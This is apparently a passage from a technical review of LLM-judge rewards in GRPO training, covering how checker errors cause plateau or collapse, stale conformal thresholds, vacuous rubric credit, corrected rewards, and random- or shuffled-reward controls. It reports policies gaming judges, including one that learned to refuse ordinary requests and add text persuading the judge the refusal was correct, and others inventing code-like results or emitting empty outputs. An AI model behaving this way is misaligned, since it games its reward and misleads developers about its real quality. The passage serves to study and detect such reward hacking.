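In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a setting where they knew every correct answer. They trained policies on sums of decimal numbers and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. The table shows the policies' accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, they scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

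| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
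| Accepts any answer with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random reduced performance by only a few points. The last three errors did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so GRPO had few reward differences to learn from and learning stalled. The programming word led to collapse because the policy learned to write code-like text with invented results.

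Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. They trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were frequent and mostly faded away if they were rarer. Phrases that went with correct answers caused a plateau in both cases, with the rarer ones spreading along with the correct answers.

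The initial error rate can therefore be misleading. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it ended up worse. How reliably the checker rewards an error also matters. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, probably because correct answers earned more reward.

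### How a threshold goes stale

The same process undermines a threshold based on a null distribution. Suppose a hypothetical judge's threshold accepts 5% of the starting policy's wrong answers and 80% of its correct ones. Those accepted wrong answers all share a learnable feature that the judge always accepts. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(its average reward), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

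| Round | Correct | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 48% | 37% | 14% | 28% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 62% | 4% | 34% | 89% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 40% | Under 1% | 60% | Almost 100% | −0.20 |
| 15 | 20% | Under 1% | 80% | Almost 100% | −0.20 |

Accuracy rises to about 62% and then falls back to 20%, while the average reward climbs from 0.20 to 0.96. The null distribution was correct at round 0, but it described wrong answers that the policy has since mostly stopped giving. Training favors the wrong answers that score highly, which breaks the exchangeability that conformal p-values need.

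A stricter threshold only briefly delays the rise in false positives. The odds that a wrong answer passes grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each round. A threshold that admits 0.5% instead of 5% therefore reaches any given false-positive rate only about 2.3 rounds later, unless it rejects every answer with the exploitable feature.

Accuracy does not always collapse when the false-positive rate among wrong answers is high. If this judge accepted every correct answer, accuracy would level off at 83%. The false-positive rate would still approach 100%, because training would eliminate the wrong answers that the judge rejects.

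### Do real judges fail this way?

False-positive control does not always survive training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that the share of answers to held-out problems that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers did not detectably improve. Under weaker judges, accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that the judge accepted. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

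In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) identified one way this happens with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical conversations, and its training reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. Part of the reward was "vacuous credit", which a judge gives for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information or action. For instance, a judge might accept a remark that guidelines vary by region when the criterion requires asking where the patient lives.

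Fan and Yoon took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, so most of the credit did not depend on the required content. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%.

One such award can reverse an update. Suppose four rollouts score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the second score is vacuous credit. The second rollout's advantage is positive because 0.6 is above the mean of 0.55. Without the vacuous credit, the rollout would score 0.4 against a mean of 0.5, and its advantage would be negative.

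Some systematic errors do not grow during training. In other studies that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests for code inflated the training reward, but their false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Policies exploited six of eight biases that researchers had planted in judges, after 68 to 478 steps, but did not exploit the other two. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

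### Refreshing the null

The most direct remedy is to rebuild the reference set from the policy's current wrong answers. This restores exchangeability, but someone has to label new answers, and wrong ones become rarer as the policy improves. At 80% accuracy, collecting 99 wrong answers takes about 500 labels.

A fresh null distribution can also leave no answers to reward. By round 5 of the hypothetical example, the judge accepts 89% of wrong answers, so no answer can pass a conformal test at the 5% level. Rejecting every answer prevents further damage and shows that the judge needs replacing, but recalibrating the judge's scores cannot restore the lost signal.

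The null may need frequent refreshes. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps mostly turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every other step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Rewarding the policy with true labels is a stronger intervention than moving a threshold, so the null would probably need refreshing at least as often.

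A developer can also update the judge. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, fine-tuning a judge on its known false positives cut the average number of such false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had caused. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Fan and Yoon update the rubric in stages. After each stage, they rewrite ambiguous criteria in light of the policy's recent answers, and keep a change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers. Each criterion's score is the lowest of three ratings, given for satisfying the criterion, containing the required content and supporting that content.

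The full method's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than that of GRPO with a fixed judge. But other training algorithms came close without changing the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the best of them reached 76.6%, compared with 76.8% for the full method. Each result comes from a single run.

The final rubric worked poorly when used from the start of a new run. The resulting model scored 9.04 on difficult medical conversations, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. This fits the idea that a judge has to match the current policy, though a single run is weak evidence.

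### Keeping a second judge or a labeled sample

Developers can also monitor the policy with a judge that plays no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this works in some cases and fails badly in others. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge and fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used each small judge's scores as rewards to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

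With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. In these runs, the gold judge's falling scores revealed the problem.

Gold scores also rose with reasoning judges, but when Liu and colleagues read one such policy's outputs, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded the judge that the refusal was correct. The same policy scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, above several much stronger models.

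Agreement scores on fixed answers did not predict these outcomes. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained on the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.94 out of 100, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge without that training scored 85.99. The gold judge gave high scores to policies trained with the first judge but marked down those trained with the second.

A second judge is useful only as long as the policy's exploits don't also work on it, and judges often share errors. A random sample of current answers, checked against human labels or an answer key where one exists, is much safer. The sample can't be used in the reward, or the policy will start to adapt to it as well.

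### Limiting drift

An old null should remain roughly valid if the policy stays close to its starting point, but even a very small KL divergence between the two can ruin a threshold. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the policy's responses. To raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 100%, the policy only has to make the accepted wrong answers 20 times as likely and stop producing the other wrong answers. Measured over wrong answers, that is a divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0 per response, which is 0.006 per token for a 500-token response.

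Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 10% would require keeping the divergence below about 0.02 per response, which leaves little room for learning. A penalty on divergence may still slow exploitation, but did not prevent it in Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges.

### Testing for change between checkpoints

The earlier permutation test, which compares a judge's false-positive rates on two models, can also compare two checkpoints. It uses random samples of prompts, with one labeled wrong answer per prompt. If the judge accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers from the first checkpoint and 15 of 100 from the second, the one-sided p-value is 0.016. If it accepts only 10 from the second, the p-value is about 0.14, so a sample of this size can easily miss a doubling of the false-positive rate. Repeated checks also need a correction, such as the running e-values described earlier.

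Comparing unlabeled scores takes less work but is much less informative, because scores should rise when the policy improves. In the hypothetical example, acceptance rises from 20% to 53% over the first two rounds while accuracy rises from 20% to 48%. Without labels, the rise in acceptance looks like healthy training, even though the false-positive rate has already passed 25%.

### Correcting the gradient

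A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the rewards instead of the threshold. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, just as it cancels a shared null. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

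They used a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so in the version without division, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1/J. This resembles a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty, and it cannot change which answers in a group have a positive advantage.

The correction helped in every comparison with real reward models in that version. The largest gain was on grade-school mathematics, where a 1-billion-parameter policy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On code, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. With artificial noise, the corrected policy sometimes beat one trained on perfect rewards, in one case by 71.0% to 65.7%. Removing noise should not by itself make a policy better than one trained on perfect rewards, so some of the benefit probably comes from the larger updates.

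The method assumes that errors are independent of the response once its correctness is known, so it doesn't account for exploitable false positives. The estimated error rates can also be wrong from the start. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them once, before training, using wrong answers they created by altering correct ones, for instance by changing numbers. One reward model accepted only 2% of these, but the policy's own mistakes may be more convincing. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, even when it used the true error rates. They also report that nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive.

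### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

False-positive control survives training only up to a point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies on medical and science questions with several versions of the same judges. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with the stronger judge, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. The ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more to compare.

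Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, even though they accepted more wrong answers than judges that explained first. Lowering the false-positive rate is therefore not always worthwhile if the judge then misses too many good answers. These results are only suggestive, because many of the differences are small, each policy counts in two comparisons, and another language model graded the final answers.

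Other evidence favors accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes training an agent to operate a phone, with a program checking the final results. A rule-based checker with 94.6% accuracy led to a success rate of 54.6%, a judge with 92.2% accuracy led to 45.4%, and two judges with 88.8% accuracy led to 42.6% and 39.9%. Of those two, the judge with fewer false positives led to better results at its best checkpoint, but the results were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

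In *QUBRIC* (2026), by contrast, policies trained with three judges of very different sizes were comparable when the judges used the same rubrics. Accuracy on a fixed test set can rule out a poor judge, but it cannot show whether a policy will learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

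## Did the judge's reward cause the improvement?

Some policies improve during training even when a coin flip decides every reward, so a gain alone does not show that the judge's rewards were informative. A better test is to train more copies of the policy with random or shuffled rewards and use their final scores as the null distribution.

### Large gains from random rewards

In the best-known example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Rewards*) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

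| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | it is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin has a Youden's J of 0, so under Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy should only drift. With the coin, accuracy instead rose almost three-quarters as much as it did with an answer key.

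The effect depends on the model and the test. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with the ground-truth reward, and the Llama models gained little or got worse with spurious rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points with rewards other than ground truth on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended.

Other researchers dispute the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardized evaluations. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the study, reports a discrepancy of about 15 points (49.4% against 64.3%). Measured from 64.3%, the random-reward gain shrinks to 6.5 points and the ground-truth gain to 14.2. Shao and colleagues reached 64.4% without training by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python. A better prompt could therefore have produced much of the gain.

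### Why noise can help

Under random rewards, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the average advantage is zero for both. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping limits decreases for both tokens but increases only for the rare one, so on balance it favors what the model already does often.

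Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% during training with random rewards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without. If those accuracy rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

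Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and policies often improved without it. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G rollouts are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. But this formula gives the same loss whether 2 or 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, and a small loss does not explain why accuracy would rise.

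A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards activate this memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), correct rewards steadily improved the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, while random rewards gave unstable results. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. A developer can measure the effect without knowing its cause, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward runs as a standard control.

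### A null distribution made of training runs

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran by far the largest set of such controls. They took checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's original training and trained each for 500 steps, some with true rewards from an answer checker and some with rewards decided by coin flips.

| Task | Checkpoints | True-reward runs | Random-reward runs |
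|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic word problems | 37 | 148 | 296 |
| Python programming | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Questions about invented facts | 12 | 24 | 96 |

On arithmetic, an early checkpoint gained less than a point on average with either true or random rewards. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones. Early in the next stage, which used more curated data, the average gain with random rewards was 26.8 points. The problems were new, so memorized answers cannot fully explain the gains.

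Changes in answer format may explain part of the improvement. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 2.5% under the main scoring rule, but 41.5% when the scorer ignored any questions the model generated after answering. All 15 random-reward runs that finished at 50% or higher fell below 50% when the scorer required the requested format.

The eight random-reward runs from the early second-stage checkpoint started at 13.5% and finished at 77.5%, 77%, 67.5%, 59%, 17.5%, 16%, 5% and 2.5%. Suppose a developer trains the same checkpoint with a judge and reaches 70%. Two of the eight random-reward runs did better, so the p-value is (2 + 1)/(8 + 1), or 0.33, despite the large gain. With one judge-trained run, the developer needs at least 19 random-reward runs to reach a p-value of 0.05.

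The developer must also select the judge-reward and random-reward runs in the same way. Someone who trains four policies with the judge and reports the best should compare it with the best of four random-reward runs. Of the 70 ways to choose four of these eight runs, 69 include at least one that finished at 59% or higher. Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. Of the 96 random-reward arithmetic runs from second-stage checkpoints, 35 reached 50% at some evaluation, but only 15 finished at 50% or higher.

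An average can mislead too, because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. At another second-stage checkpoint, three of the eight random-reward runs rose from 26% to between 71% and 89.5%, and the other five got worse. The average gain was about 13 points, but a two-sided sign-flip test on the eight changes gives p = 0.32. Mao and colleagues also started 32 random-reward runs from the last checkpoint they studied. The best reached 78%, but 25 got worse and the average change was −6.6 points.

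### The limit set by few runs

Runs with the same random seed can share prompts and other random choices, so researchers often compare them in pairs with a sign-flip test. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Paired seeds | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 14 | 0.00012 |

With five pairs of runs, the p-value cannot get as low as 0.05, however large the gap, and with six it can only if all six differences have the same sign. A larger test set makes each run's score more precise but does not add runs.

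Mao and colleagues compared true and random rewards in 53 tests. After Holm's correction, every p-value was 1, even though the average gaps were as large as 98.5 points. For any result to remain significant, the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.05/53, which takes at least 12 pairs. The arithmetic and programming tests had only four pairs each, and the tests on invented facts had two, so these results do not suggest that true and random rewards work equally well.

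Pairing also left half of the random-reward runs in each arithmetic test unused. If all runs are independent, an analyst can instead shuffle the labels across all four true-reward and eight random-reward runs, which gives 495 labelings. At the checkpoint where random rewards gained 26.8 points, all four true-reward runs beat all eight random-reward runs, so the one-sided p-value is 1/495, or 0.002. Even this p-value would not be significant after correction for 53 tests. The test would also not isolate the effect of the reward, because the random-reward runs had an extra term in their training loss.

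Another experiment, which used more seeds and replaced the training questions with random tokens, found a clear difference. In all 32 paired runs, accuracy changed more when the prompt kept its mathematics instructions than when the whole prompt was random. The p-value was 2/2³², the smallest possible, and the result remained significant after correction for all 290 exploratory tests. But accuracy often fell. Only four runs with the instructions gained more than 10 points, and no runs without them did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.125).

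### Testing whether two rewards work equally well

A developer may also want to show that an expensive reward adds nothing useful. This calls for an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin. A nonsignificant difference is not enough, since a small study can easily miss a real one.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 14 paired seeds. A dense reward gives separate credit to different parts of an answer. To compute it, they cut each answer at five points, sampled several continuations from each point, and used the share that reached the correct result to estimate how promising the answer was so far. A segment earned credit if it raised that estimate.

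With a low weight on the dense reward, the policies were equivalent to those from ordinary GRPO within 3 percentage points. Two one-sided tests rejected a deficit of 3 points or more and a lead of 3 points or more. Whether such tests can show equivalence also depends on the number of seeds. For example, if the average difference were 0.5 points and the standard deviation across seeds were 3 points, the larger of the two p-values would be about 0.004 with 14 seeds but about 0.07 with five.

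The equivalence margin is wide for this experiment. Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy by 5.6 points, so a dense reward that added or removed half of that gain would still count as equivalent. Most of the paper's later studies used a margin of 1 or 2 points. The 14-seed result does rule out a large benefit, and a high weight on the dense reward clearly lowered accuracy, by 12.4 points in eight paired seeds.

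Singh and colleagues also tried a test that needs less compute because it compares individual updates rather than whole training runs. They measured how closely the dense reward's update aligned with the direction that should improve accuracy. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 for the real reward and −0.01 after they shuffled its values within each answer. But in training with the high weight, the similarity stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. A reward can therefore score far higher than its shuffled version on single updates and still make the policy worse.

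### What should a shuffled reward keep?

Coin flips remove all information from the reward, but they also change how many prompts contribute to training. In Xin's data, about 65% of groups of eight received identical rewards and so produced no update. With fair coin flips, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would receive identical rewards, so a coin-flip run would get updates from almost three times as many groups as the run it is meant to match.

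Shuffling the real rewards keeps more of their structure. Suppose a batch has three prompts with four answers each. The judge rewards all four answers to the easy prompt, two to the medium prompt, and none to the hard prompt.

| Null reward | What it keeps | Prompts that produce an update |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled within each group | Each group's mean, spread and set of advantages | Only the medium one |
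| Shuffled across the batch | The batch's mean and spread | Each prompt, with 94% probability |
| Fair coin flips | Neither the rewards nor their average | Each prompt, with 87.5% probability |

Shuffling rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt matches GRPO most closely. The shuffled rewards still determine which prompts produce updates, so this tests whether the policy improved because of how the judge ranked answers within a group. If policies trained on shuffled rewards improve just as much, the judge may have helped only by picking useful prompts, or not at all. Shuffling across the whole batch also removes the information about prompts.

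The developer has to repeat the whole training run with shuffled rewards, because a different reward leads to different rollouts. The judge also has to score the new rollouts for both shuffles, but not for coin flips. The random-reward studies described here used answer checkers for their true rewards. No published study appears to have trained policies on shuffled judge scores as a null for a judge's effect.

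### Matching difficulty and label frequencies

A shuffle can also keep specific features that might explain a gain. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) give a good example from supervised training in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They asked whether a model's coding skill leaves traces in choices unrelated to code. They took a small public model and trained one copy, the teacher, on programming. They then found 5,664 ordinary prompts on which the original model was almost undecided between two words, such as "tie" and "jacket", and recorded which word the teacher chose. Finally, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, only on these choices.

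The student scored 51.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The researchers trained other students on the same prompts with different labels to check whether the teacher's choices led to this score.

| Labels in the control | Control's score | Student's lead in points | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's choices, shuffled with word counts and difficulty matched | 45.9% | 5.3 | 4 |
| Teacher's choices, shuffled across all prompts | 46.2% | 5.0 | 4 |
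| Original model's own choices | 46.7% | 4.6 | 4 |

The matched shuffle is the strictest of the three. It preserves how often each word appears as a label and, within each group of prompts of similar difficulty, how many labels differ from the original model's choice. The student's lead over this control therefore cannot come from word frequencies or from training on a different mix of easy and hard prompts. The remaining explanation is the link between each prompt and the teacher's answer to it.

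The researchers repeated the experiment with five new teachers and sets of prompts, and trained three students for each. All 15 students beat their matched controls, by 4.8 points on average. Students with the same teacher and prompts are not independent, so a two-sided sign-flip test should flip their signs together, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Treating the 15 results as independent would wrongly give 0.00006. The effect looks consistent, but five teachers are too few for this test to confirm it at the 5% level.

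A developer could also shuffle rewards to check whether a judge improved a policy only by rewarding long answers. The developer would sort each prompt's rollouts by length and swap rewards only between rollouts of similar length. This would keep most of the judge's preference for length but remove its other information about which answer is better. If a prompt has eight rollouts in four pairs, there are 16 possible arrangements of the rewards. If policies trained on the shuffled rewards improve as much as those trained on the real ones, the preference for length may be enough to explain the gain. Runs with coin-flip rewards can show whether the policy would have improved even without that preference.
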